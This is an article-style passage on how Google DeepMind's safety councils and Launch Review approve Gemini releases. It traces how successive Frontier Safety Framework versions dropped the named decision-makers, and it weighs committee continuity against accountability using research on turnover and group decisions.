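# Safety review by committee at Google DeepMind and what happens to it when leaders change

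## The bodies that review safety at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. It develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Before Google releases a new Gemini model, groups of senior staff review it for safety. Most of these groups give advice, and one, Launch Review, approves releases. Google DeepMind also publishes the Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling the most severe risks, but the current version does not identify who makes the final judgement.

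That gap matters most when the leaders change. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run the laboratory, handed its daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Review by committee may survive such a change better than review by one powerful individual, but it may also make it hard for outsiders to find out who made a decision. The arrangements described here are those of early 2026, before the handover.

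### The framework and its terms

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of procedures for spotting dangerous abilities in Google's most capable models and reducing the danger before release. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. The framework covers only the worst outcomes, and Google has separate policies for more familiar problems, such as content that endangers children.

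The central term is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as a level of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determine the minimum abilities it would need. There are CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation of people, and speeding up or automating AI research. For example, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

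A model that reaches a CCL can still be released. Developers add safeguards and then estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains. They support the estimate with a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

Deciding what is "acceptable" requires judgment. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it allows reviewers to weigh safety against innovation. They may also count it in a model's favour that a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, since another similar model then adds less risk. Two careful groups could disagree about the same test results, so the outcome can depend on which group reviews them.

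### The Responsibility and Safety Council

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) has the longest public record of these bodies. In early 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the council advises teams and evaluates their research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general statement of what it will pursue in AI.

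Google DeepMind (2023) gave the fullest account of the RSC's procedure in October 2023, when it answered questions from the British government ahead of the AI Safety Summit. A staff team called Responsible Development and Innovation first worked with a model's developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document setting out the model's risks, benefits and planned safeguards. The RSC then read the assessment and test results, and recommended whether development or deployment should go ahead and on what conditions. Its members were a "rotating set" of senior leaders, meant to represent different teams and functions.

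In the same answer, Google DeepMind wrote that the RSC had met regularly for more than five years, which would put its start in 2018 or earlier. A year before that answer, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. The RSC is probably that committee under a new name, since the dates overlap and the job is nearly the same, though neither account explains the change.

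The membership seems to have changed along with the name. The 2022 committee had a rotating group of experts that included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety specialists, engineers, security experts and policy staff. A year later, the council was described as a group of senior leaders. This change could have made the council's advice harder to ignore, but it could also have added more people who were responsible for releasing products. Without a list of members, it is hard to say which effect was larger, or whether the two descriptions just emphasise different things.

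AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is the committee's best-documented case. Before releasing it, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields including biology, biosecurity and human rights. The specialists concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and many argued for free access. The team had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the specialists persuaded it to include them with clear labels. The committee then endorsed a set of releases that included open-source code and a public database.

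This is decent evidence that the review involved real work and that outside advice altered the result, but weaker evidence about the committee's power. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, including Ibrahim, were DeepMind staff writing about a success. They mention that reviewers sometimes suggested changing or slowing work, but give no example of the committee stopping a project against its developers' wishes.

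### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The council focuses on the extreme risks that very powerful systems could bring, a narrower and longer-term subject than the RSC's. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that the council analyses these risks and makes recommendations on safety measures. Legg was a co-author, so this description comes from the council's leader.

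The two councils work closely together, but Google DeepMind has not explained how they divide a case that raises questions for both, such as a model that could help with AI research. Under version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, the AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the laboratory was putting the rules into practice, a duty that came close to ownership of the framework. Version 3.1 does not include this duty.

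### Launch Review and the councils above it

Launch Review is a Google DeepMind forum that reviews model launches and "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's annual account of its responsible AI work. The public description of the forum is one sentence long and leaves out who chairs it, who sits on it, and what evidence it must see before approving a model. The forum covers only models. Applications that Google builds with a model go through other reviews, some of which have their own forums.

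The AGI Futures Council sits higher in the company and is less involved with individual models. Its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors, and Google has not named a chair. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety, scientific "moonshots" and international standards. Google does not say that the council approves releases.

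Having directors on a council also doesn't give the board a written duty. In May 2026 SHARE (2026), an investor organisation in Toronto, argued that Alphabet's board had eliminated clear accountability for overseeing AI risks. Together with Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension, it filed a shareholder proposal to write that oversight into the charter of the board's audit committee. SHARE made its argument in a press release campaigning for this change, so its account may be one-sided. But the AGI Futures Council, as Google describes it, does lack a formal responsibility that shareholders could hold it to.

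Google DeepMind (2025) listed Google's Trust and Compliance Council in version 2.0 of the framework as one of the bodies that might approve the plan for a risky model. The council's name suggests a group for the whole of Google, but the framework didn't describe its leader, members or other duties. The 2023 answer to the British government described another company-level group, the Responsible AI Council, in which senior executives assessed "novel and high-risk issues". It is unclear how the two councils relate or whether both still meet.

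### Who advises and who approves

The current descriptions suggest a clear division of labour: the RSC evaluates and advises, the AGI Safety Council recommends, and Launch Review approves.

The 2026 *Progress Report* confirms only the last part, that Launch Review approves releases. It mentions neither the RSC nor the AGI Safety Council. The neat division therefore comes from combining separate publications. Google does not say in any of them that the councils' advice must reach Launch Review, or what happens if Launch Review disagrees with it.

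Earlier documents make the councils sound stronger. Under version 2.0 of the framework, a model that came close to a CCL triggered a response plan, which bodies "such as" the two councils and the Trust and Compliance Council had to review and approve. Two months later, in a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Google (2025) called the RSC Google DeepMind's "governance body" and wrote that "RSC decisions inform releases". In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) credited the RSC with implementing safeguards, although the people under review usually do that.

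These descriptions can be partly reconciled. A council could approve the plan for dealing with a risk while a different forum approves the release. "Decisions inform releases" fits this arrangement too, since a decision can inform another without settling it. Most likely, the councils have had real authority over parts of the process and Launch Review has the last word on release. But this inference is tentative because it rests on a few verbs, most of them in documents written to reassure governments and the public.

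### What is not public

Google's descriptions of these bodies omit the full list of members, whether and how the groups vote, and how many members must be present for a decision to count. There are no published minutes, and nothing indicates whether any member can veto a release or whether any group has ever refused one. The names of the leaders of the RSC and the AGI Safety Council are public, but there is no public rule for choosing their successors or for who takes over if one of them leaves suddenly.

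When version 2.0 of the framework came out, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and "head of governance", spoke for it alongside King in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). The framework's section on governance gave the head of governance no duty, though the title suggests someone who would answer for the outcome.

Google DeepMind may well have internal rules on all of these points, but outsiders have to take that on trust. The company says in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with procedures for escalating problems. A reviewer at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, thought the new version an improvement overall but objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that it does not settle who can block a deployment or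 what happens when internal teams disagree.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a new Gemini model is good enough at helping attackers break into computer systems to reach the cyber CCL. The table shows the steps for handling it under version 3.1 of the framework, with Launch Review added from the *Progress Report*.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before the first external release, staff run "early warning evaluations", tests of specific dangerous abilities. The model crosses an alert threshold, which sits a little below the CCL. | Not identified |
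| Response plan | Staff assess how close the model is to the CCL, bring in experts "as needed" and draw up a plan. | Not identified |
| Reaching the CCL | Someone concludes that the model has reached the cyber CCL. | Not identified |
| Safeguards | Developers add protections such as monitoring and user verification. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. | Not identified |
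| Residual risk | Staff estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case. | Not identified |
| Acceptance | The "appropriate governance function" judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. | Not identified |
| Release | The model goes to Launch Review for approval. | Launch Review, members not public |
| After release | If new evidence materially changes the safety case, it goes back to the "appropriate governance function". | Not identified |

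For most of the early stages, the framework says only that "we" will act, without naming who is responsible. That is normal in a company document, but some of these choices matter more than they seem to. If staff judge that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, their response plan may be just to update the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the old threshold was too cautious, but the decision is also obviously open to commercial pressure, and the framework does not specify who must agree to it.

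The later stages can also be bypassed. The governance function may give a small number of trusted testers access to a model before the full capability assessment if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Because the cyber CCL concerns misuse by outsiders, Google's employees can use the model without any decision by the governance function. The rule for the CCLs on AI research is stricter and also covers high-risk uses inside Google.

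The most important uncertainty is whether the same body decides both that a model is safe enough and that it should be released. The "appropriate governance function" might be the RSC, the AGI Safety Council or another group, and it might vary from model to model. It might also be Launch Review itself, which would then make both decisions. If it is a separate body, people with no stake in the launch date could stop a model before it reached the launch meeting. The public documents are compatible with either arrangement, though the two would differ greatly as checks on a hurried release.

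### Continuity and accountability

Continuity of review and accountability are easy to confuse when judging a review system. Continuity means the same checks are still made, to the same standard, after the people making them change. Accountability means an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision and face consequences for it.

A review body can have continuity without accountability, or the reverse. A committee might hold every new model to the same written pass mark. If all its members left within a year and their replacements applied the same mark, the review would have continuity. But if the committee kept its membership and decisions secret, nobody would have to explain why it had passed a model that later did serious damage. A single named safety officer, by contrast, might have to justify a bad release to the board and lose the job over it. That officer would be accountable,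 but the review would lack continuity if the successor dropped half the tests.

Google DeepMind says the RSC has met regularly since 2018 or earlier, apparently through a change of name, which gives it some claim to continuity. But its standard for judging safety may have changed over that time, and outsiders cannot see it. The RSC is also only partly accountable. Ibrahim and King were publicly its co-chairs, so outsiders knew whom to ask about its advice, but the power to approve a release belonged to a forum whose members Google has not named.

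## How a committee can outlast its members, and how it can fail to

A committee can go on meeting after every one of its original members has left. The argument that this keeps review steady has four premises:

- Members rarely all leave at once.
- The members who stay remember past decisions and the reasons for them.
- Newcomers learn the committee's standards from those members.
- No one departure leaves the post empty, so somebody is always there to carry out the review.

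The point about the empty post is nearly true by definition, although losing one person can still badly weaken the committee if nobody else understands, say, biological weapons. The other points are claims about how people behave, and each can be wrong independently of the others. Most of the members might leave in the same year, those who stay might remember what they decided but not why, and newcomers might arrive after the people who could have taught them have gone.

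Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that a committee will keep doing what it did before. Members who have approved every release with little scrutiny for five years will probably teach newcomers to do the same.

### How much the number of members helps

Suppose that each person stays through a given year with probability 0.8, and that one person's departure has no effect on anyone else's. (The 0.8 is invented for illustration and doesn't describe turnover at Google.) A single safety officer then stays through the year with probability 0.80. For a committee of five, let the review count as continuous if at least three members stay. The chance of that is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five stay:

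10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three members stay and which four stay, respectively. So the committee is clearly safer than the officer over one year.

The advantage disappears quickly if nobody fills the vacancies. Each person's chance of staying for three years is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the chance that at least three of the original five stay that long is 0.52. After four years, the committee has a 0.33 chance of keeping its majority, while the officer has a 0.41 chance of still being there. A majority is more likely to remain than any one person only while each person's chance of staying is above one half. Adding members barely changes this. A committee of nine has a 0.98 chance of keeping its majority for one year, but only 0.53 for three.

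Lasting continuity depends more on overlap between old and new people than on how many of them there are. Suppose the committee fills its vacancies every year, and the newcomers learn the job before anyone else leaves. It then has to keep only three of its five experienced members each year, and the chance of doing so three years running is about 0.84. An officer could get a similar benefit by training a deputy. If either can carry on the review, and they fill any gap each year, the chance over three years is 0.88.

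| Situation | One officer | At least three of five members |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Three years, no replacements | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Three years, with yearly replacement and training | 0.51 without a deputy | 0.84 |
| One year, with a 10% chance of a reorganisation that removes the whole body | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The last row adds the risk that a reorganisation abolishes the whole committee. If the chance of that is 10% each year, all the one-year figures fall by a tenth. Adding members cannot then raise the result above 0.90, because the reorganisation would end the committee whatever its size. Large companies do face this risk, and in 2026 Google moved its model-testing staff out of the laboratory.

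The assumption that members leave independently probably matters most. Colleagues often leave for a shared reason, such as a dispute with management or an offer from a rival, and if all five members always stayed or left together, the committee's one-year figure would drop back to 0.80. The results also depend heavily on the threshold of three. If one experienced member is enough to preserve the committee's memory, the three-year figure without replacements rises from 0.52 to 0.97. If the review depends on one particular expert, the committee is no safer than the officer. The model also leaves out the possibility that all five members stay but lower their standards under a new boss.

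### Whether members pass on what they know

Experienced members are only useful if they can still work with the new ones. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory system" for the way a group divides up knowledge and draws on it. On a safety committee, this would include knowing whom to ask about a cyber test and who tends to underestimate risk.

This kind of memory can go out of date. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) describes an experiment that Lewis and other colleagues published in 2007. Groups learned to work together, and some then swapped one member for a newcomer before doing an assembly task. The remaining members kept relying on the old division of knowledge, which no longer matched the group, and the group's performance suffered. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) reports that these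 groups did worse even than groups whose membership had changed completely.

That complicates the argument for committees, since the remaining members' memory was part of the problem. But when the experimenters coached groups to pause and reflect on what their members knew, the harm disappeared, and these groups outperformed groups whose membership had not changed. A review committee could easily do the same after each appointment.

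How members communicate also seems to matter. In their own experiment, Argote and colleagues had 109 groups of four people build a small program for filtering news. Members sat at separate computers and sent each other text messages. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in others all messages went through one central member. After half an hour of practice, the experimenters replaced one member in some groups with a newcomer who had the same training.

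Turnover affected the two kinds of group differently. Among groups where everyone could talk to everyone, those with a newcomer made about 0.7 more errors than stable ones, but that estimate is too noisy to show harm by itself. Among groups that sent messages through a central member, those with a newcomer made about 1.6 fewer errors, a large difference given an overall average of about two. A second task, thinking up improvements to the program, showed the same pattern. Argote and colleagues suggest that a newcomer can see at once how a centralised group works. Members of those groups also directed more of their messages to the newcomer.

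A computer simulation in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* produced a similar result. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover harmed teams more, particularly on tasks that could not be divided into separate parts.

For a safety committee, this suggests that a fixed procedure may protect continuity better than long-serving members do. The RSC had something like this in 2023, when a staff team prepared a standard assessment before the council met. But the staff may then hold much of the committee's knowledge of past reviews, and they could leave or move while the members stay the same.

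The error counts don't carry over to a company, because the members of these groups had known each other for half an hour, while senior managers may have worked together for years. *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* notes that most research finds a change of members hurts a group, with exceptions for creative work. Argote and colleagues chose creative tasks, so their newcomers may have helped more than they would on a committee that is supposed to apply the same standard every time.

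### Whether groups decide better

Continuity is worth more if the committee makes good decisions. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, left its rate-setting committee thinking that groups were slow to act. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this on students, mostly from Princeton, who played two games both alone and in groups of five. Each game ran for 20 sessions.

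One game used an electronic urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point the mix shifted to 70% of one colour, and players had to guess which. They started with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct guess and lost one for each draw by which they missed the moment of the change. Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups guessed correctly 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%, after about the same number of draws.

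In the other game, players set interest rates in a simulated economy to keep unemployment and inflation near their targets. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3, again with no significant difference in delay. Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much information players waited for, but they were sure that groups took more time.

Players also did better alone after playing in a group, which is some evidence that people learn from fellow members. *Leadership in Groups*, a later experiment by Blinder and Morgan, found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. In *Committees versus individuals*, a similar experiment at the London School of Economics, groups again did better than individuals, partly because members could share information.

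These results are decent evidence that several people catch mistakes that one person would miss. They apply less well to a decision to release an AI model, because the students shared one goal and soon learned their scores, whereas reviewers may disagree about how much risk is worth taking and may never learn whether they were right. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately, even under majority rule, when the group didn't need their votes. That is worrying for safety review, because the lone doubter on a committee may be the person who has spotted the danger.

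### The problem of many hands

The cases for and against committees both start from the fact that no one member is essential. If five people endorse a release that goes badly wrong, each can say that the other four would have passed it anyway. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes "difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any official".

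In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that individuals can be responsible for what a group does. Thompson asks whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted out of ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it worked for one member, it would work for every member.

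Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. A committee member may well be responsible for accepting a safety case with a test missing, even if no member is responsible for a whole cyber attack.

Other philosophers think the original problem was overstated. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that it is "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. In another paper, they distinguish a responsibility "void", where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Safety review looks more like the fragmented case, because one person sets the alert threshold, another writes the safety case and a third votes to accept it.

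The reply is convincing as philosophy, but outsiders can't apply Thompson's tests unless they know who took part, what those people knew and how they voted. A committee that publishes its members' names and votes could be easier to hold to account than a named officer who works in secret.

The evidence is mixed on whether sharing a decision makes people behave worse. Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022), in *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, ran three experiments in which almost 2,000 participants chose between money for themselves and money for charity. In the first, 21.4% of people voting in groups of 49 chose the money for themselves, compared with 21.1% of people deciding alone. In the second, voters in groups of five took money from the charity 44% of the time, compared with 51% for individuals. Hansson and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found the opposite, with people in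 groups of eight more willing to let mice die for money. These experiments did not test decisions made under a launch deadline or with a boss present.

Outsiders seem to go easier on people who cause harm together. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked 1,002 Americans how much punishment a character deserved. In one story, a climber knowingly straps a friend into a faulty harness, and the friend falls to her death. Participants assigned less punishment when the character acted with others than when she acted alone, whether the death was intended or accidental. There was no such difference when an attempt to kill failed. People might judge a company committee more harshly than a group of friends because its members have a duty to prevent harm, but the result fits the worry that sharing a decision reduces the blame each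 member receives.

Thompson proposes that organisations add overseers with the specific duty of watching how decisions are made and fixing or reporting the flaws, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to do so. British banking rules similarly assign duties to named senior managers. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these qualities are hard to combine, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

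Overseers also need duties that don't conflict. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the main US regulator of offshore drilling had to both promote the industry and police it, and the government later split the agency up. A body responsible for both judging a model's safety and meeting its launch date would face a similar conflict.

A person who is given responsibility also needs the power to act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an official commission recommended a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating American intelligence. The government created the post, but according to Thompson, the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

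## What the Frontier Safety Framework says about who decides

Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, and only version 2.0 names any internal councils. That version lists most of them as examples, and it does not identify the body that decides whether to release a dangerous model.

| Version | Plan for a model near a CCL | Decision before release | Review of the framework |
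|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "we will formulate a response plan" | No body given | "reviewed periodically", no body given |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Approval by "bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Trust and Compliance Council | "the appropriate corporate governance body" | The AGI Safety Council reviews "the implementation of the Framework" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | No approval mentioned | "the appropriate governance function" | "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
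| 3.1 (April 2026) | No approval mentioned | "the appropriate governance function" | "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

Version 1.0 had no governance section, which is not surprising because Google DeepMind presented it as a first attempt that it hoped to put into practice by early 2025. Some models could not be released until tests showed that their safeguards met a target, but the text did not specify who would decide whether the target had been met. The company was still "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model crossed a threshold.

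### The councils in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework named the three councils as possible approvers of a response plan. The list used "and/or", so approval by any one of them would have been enough, and "such as", so a body not on the list could have approved it. The plan is also drawn up early, possibly long before anyone decides whether to release the model.

"The appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached a CCL could go into "general availability". General availability meant a public release for production use without significant restrictions on users, so the rule did not cover a restricted trial. Neither the framework nor Google DeepMind's announcement of it, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), named the body.

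The AGI Safety Council's periodic review was the only firm assignment, because that sentence named the council without a "such as". If Google had dissolved the council or given the job to another group, it would have had to edit the policy or leave a false statement in it.

Outsiders did use the names. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 online comparison of company policies, quoted the sentence about the three councils as Google's provision, alongside entries on Anthropic's board and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews risks.

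### What changed in version 3.0

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the governance section, including every council's name. It also removed the requirement for someone to approve a response plan, which probably matters more. Under version 2.0, staff who thought a model was still safely below a CCL needed a governance body to agree to their plan. Under the later versions, they may still need that agreement internally, but the company no longer promises it. The company also removed a sentence saying that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold.

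A broader process replaced the AGI Safety Council's duty. At least once a year, the company would assess whether the framework was adequate and whether it had followed its own rules, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review the result. The yearly minimum is an improvement, since the earlier wording, "periodically", set none. Readers can no longer tell whether the AGI Safety Council is one of those bodies, though it may well be.

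The wording for the release decision also changed, from a governance "body" to a governance "function". A body is normally a group of people, while a function could be a department, a committee or a single official, such as a safety officer.

Whatever this function is, its responsibilities have grown with each version. Version 3.0 began requiring its approval for external deployments in general, not only full public releases, and for large internal deployments of models that had reached a CCL for AI research. Version 3.1 changed the internal requirement from "large scale" deployments to "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to build Google's internal security infrastructure. It also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and the function must accept the remaining risk at those levels too.

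The function also has more room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and found that the definitions of several CCLs had become less precise. For example, a model reached one of the cyber CCLs in version 2.0 if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Version 3.0 replaced that number with the current test of "sufficient uplift", or enough extra help. Two committees could disagree much more about what is "sufficient" than about whether costs had fallen tenfold, so it matters more which committee is asked.

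### The governance section of version 3.1

Version 3.1 has a three-sentence section called "Governance and Accountability". In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive", says it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels, and adds that there are "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures".

Readers learn that at least three kinds of review exist and that staff can escalate a problem, but not what sort of problem gets escalated or who receives it.

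Version 3.1 names no internal council, office or person from the overview to the end of the glossary, and neither does version 3.0. The new glossary separately defines external, low-risk external, internal and high-risk internal deployments, but it doesn't define "governance function".

It is even unclear which part of the company the function belongs to. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, notes that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", though version 3.0 had already made this change. The change may be only stylistic, but the new wording would fit a decision-maker either in the laboratory or elsewhere in Google.

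Version 3.1 tightened one rule that binds the function. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting a model's risk with "if, for example", which allowed the company to accept the risk on other grounds. The new version drops "for example". The conditions still depend on phrases such as "an acceptable level", so the practical effect may be small.

### Who signed the announcements

The public announcements name more people than the rules do. Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe signed the announcement of version 1.0, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), which credited the laboratory's Frontier Safety Team with coordinating the work. The announcement of version 2.0 was unsigned but listed nine people who had led the update, including Hassabis, Dafoe, Dragan, Four Flynn, King and Tom Lue.

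*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0. Google DeepMind did not publish a separate announcement for version 3.1 but added a short note to the page for 3.0 on 17 April 2026, under the three existing signatures.

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework ended with acknowledgements that named the leaders of the work, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no acknowledgements. Shane Legg was listed among the leaders for 1.0 but only among the contributors to 2.0, the version that gave Legg's council the job of reviewing implementation.

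King and Dragan appear as signatories or leaders from version 1.0 to 3.0, which is decent evidence of continuity among the people who shape the rules but poor evidence of who applies them. King also co-chaired the RSC and so may have applied the rules as well as shaped them, but no version of the framework assigns any decision to an individual.

### Should the framework name the decision-maker?

The best argument for general wording is that it stays accurate. A 2022 policy naming the Institutional Review Committee, the RSC's apparent predecessor, would have been out of date a year later. With general wording, the rule that someone must accept the risk before release stays in force through a reorganisation, even if nobody updates the document. Different risks may also need different reviewers. A group well placed to judge how much a model helps with biological weapons might not be the right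 one to judge a model that speeds up AI research.

Companies also have a legal reason for caution because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, detailed commitments may expose them to liability. If Google named a council and then sent a model to a different but equally competent one, it could be breaking its own rules without making anyone less safe. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the accountability such frameworks are supposed to provide.

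Because the wording is general, it could stay accurate even if the review became weaker. Suppose the RSC judged one Gemini model in March, and a committee run by the product teams judged the next one in June. The second committee could apply a much lower standard, and Google could still publish the same text without saying anything false.

The word "appropriate" makes this worse, because someone has to choose which function is appropriate for a given model and the framework doesn't specify who. An executive who wanted a quick release could, in principle, pick reviewers more likely to approve it. There is no evidence that this has happened at Google, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if it did.

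Naming a council would only partly solve the problem. If the framework introduced the council with loose wording like "such as", the company could move the work elsewhere without a visible edit. Even if the framework firmly assigned the work to the council, the company could replace every member and keep the council's name.

Other companies name offices, which remain when the people who hold them leave. Under Amazon's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, any test result above the critical threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board of four office-holders, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk. Google could do the same, or keep its general wording and publish a separate, dated list of the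 bodies that currently fill each role.

Google published three revisions of the framework in the 23 months after version 1.0, so it had regular chances to correct a council's name. Keeping the framework accurate is a good reason to leave out the names of individuals, but a much weaker reason to leave out every body and office.

### Outside assessments

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Google DeepMind came fifth overall with 20%, but tenth on risk governance with 12%. The median governance score was 20%, and the highest were 49% for Anthropic, 38% for G42 and 35% for OpenAI.

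The assessors lowered Google DeepMind's score for "advisory and challenge" functions because version 3.0 of the framework had replaced the three councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The company received 10% for explaining its governance structure to outsiders, compared with 90% for Microsoft and 75% for Amazon. It scored higher for having a set procedure for deciding whether to release a model, a measure on which ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50%. These results fit the framework's text, which is fairly clear about when a decision must happen but vague about who makes it.

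Governance also had the widest gap between what a typical company promised and the best promises any company made. A company that copied the best provision from any of the 12 on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long used risk committees and internal audits, so AI companies could adopt these existing practices. By contrast, nobody yet has a settled method for measuring how much risk a frontier model adds.

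These scores measure what companies write down, so the 12% is good evidence that Google DeepMind tells outsiders little but weak evidence that its committees do a poor job. Stelling and colleagues stress that a company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public description, and that reasonable assessors could disagree about individual scores. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came second on governance.

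The assessment covered version 3.0, before Google added the governance section. That section would probably not raise the score much. SaferAI gives a company 10% for barely acknowledging a practice and 25% for describing it with limited information, and three sentences without a named body or procedure would fall somewhere in that range.

The GovAI reviewer called the new section "thin". The governance section of version 2.0 was about as short but named three councils, so the complaint is about content more than length. The reviewer also criticised the framework for involving outside experts only "as needed", without saying what they would see or do, but praised the new capability levels and stricter security. This was one researcher's opinion, not GovAI's official position. The objection to the governance section is still hard to dispute, because anyone can check it against the text.

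Google does not seem to have replied publicly to either assessment, and it has not explained why it removed the councils. Flynn and colleagues wrote that version 3.0 drew on lessons from using the earlier versions, but did not mention the change in governance. The note on 3.1 doesn't mention the new section either, although the document's list of changes does. Stelling and colleagues contrast this kind of silence with how Anthropic acted in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. That was arguably a bigger retreat than deleting the names of three councils, but Anthropic published its reasons at length, so outsiders could at least dispute them.

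## Earlier review bodies at Google and DeepMind that were closed or reorganised

Between 2014 and 2019, Google and DeepMind set up at least four other bodies to review their AI work. Google has since closed its external advisory council and DeepMind Health's review panel, and broken up its Responsible Innovation team. The fate of DeepMind's original ethics board is unclear.

A review body can fail because its leader leaves, its parent company reorganises, or people stop accepting its members as legitimate. Having more members protects mainly against the loss of a leader, and it is hard to show that a leader's departure alone ended any of the four bodies.

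| Body | Period | Members | What it could do | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board | Promised in 2014, convened in 2016 | Never published | Never published | Not known |
| DeepMind Health reviewers | 2016 to 2018 | Nine public figures | Inspect, hire experts, publish | Google took over the health unit |
| Google's external advisory council | About a week in 2019 | Eight planned | Advise | Protest over its members |
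| Responsible Innovation team | 2018 to 2024 | About 30 staff | Assess projects and ask for changes | The founder left and Google moved most of the staff |

### The ethics board promised in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to the article *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind had insisted that Google create an ethics board, but the companies did not explain its purpose. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

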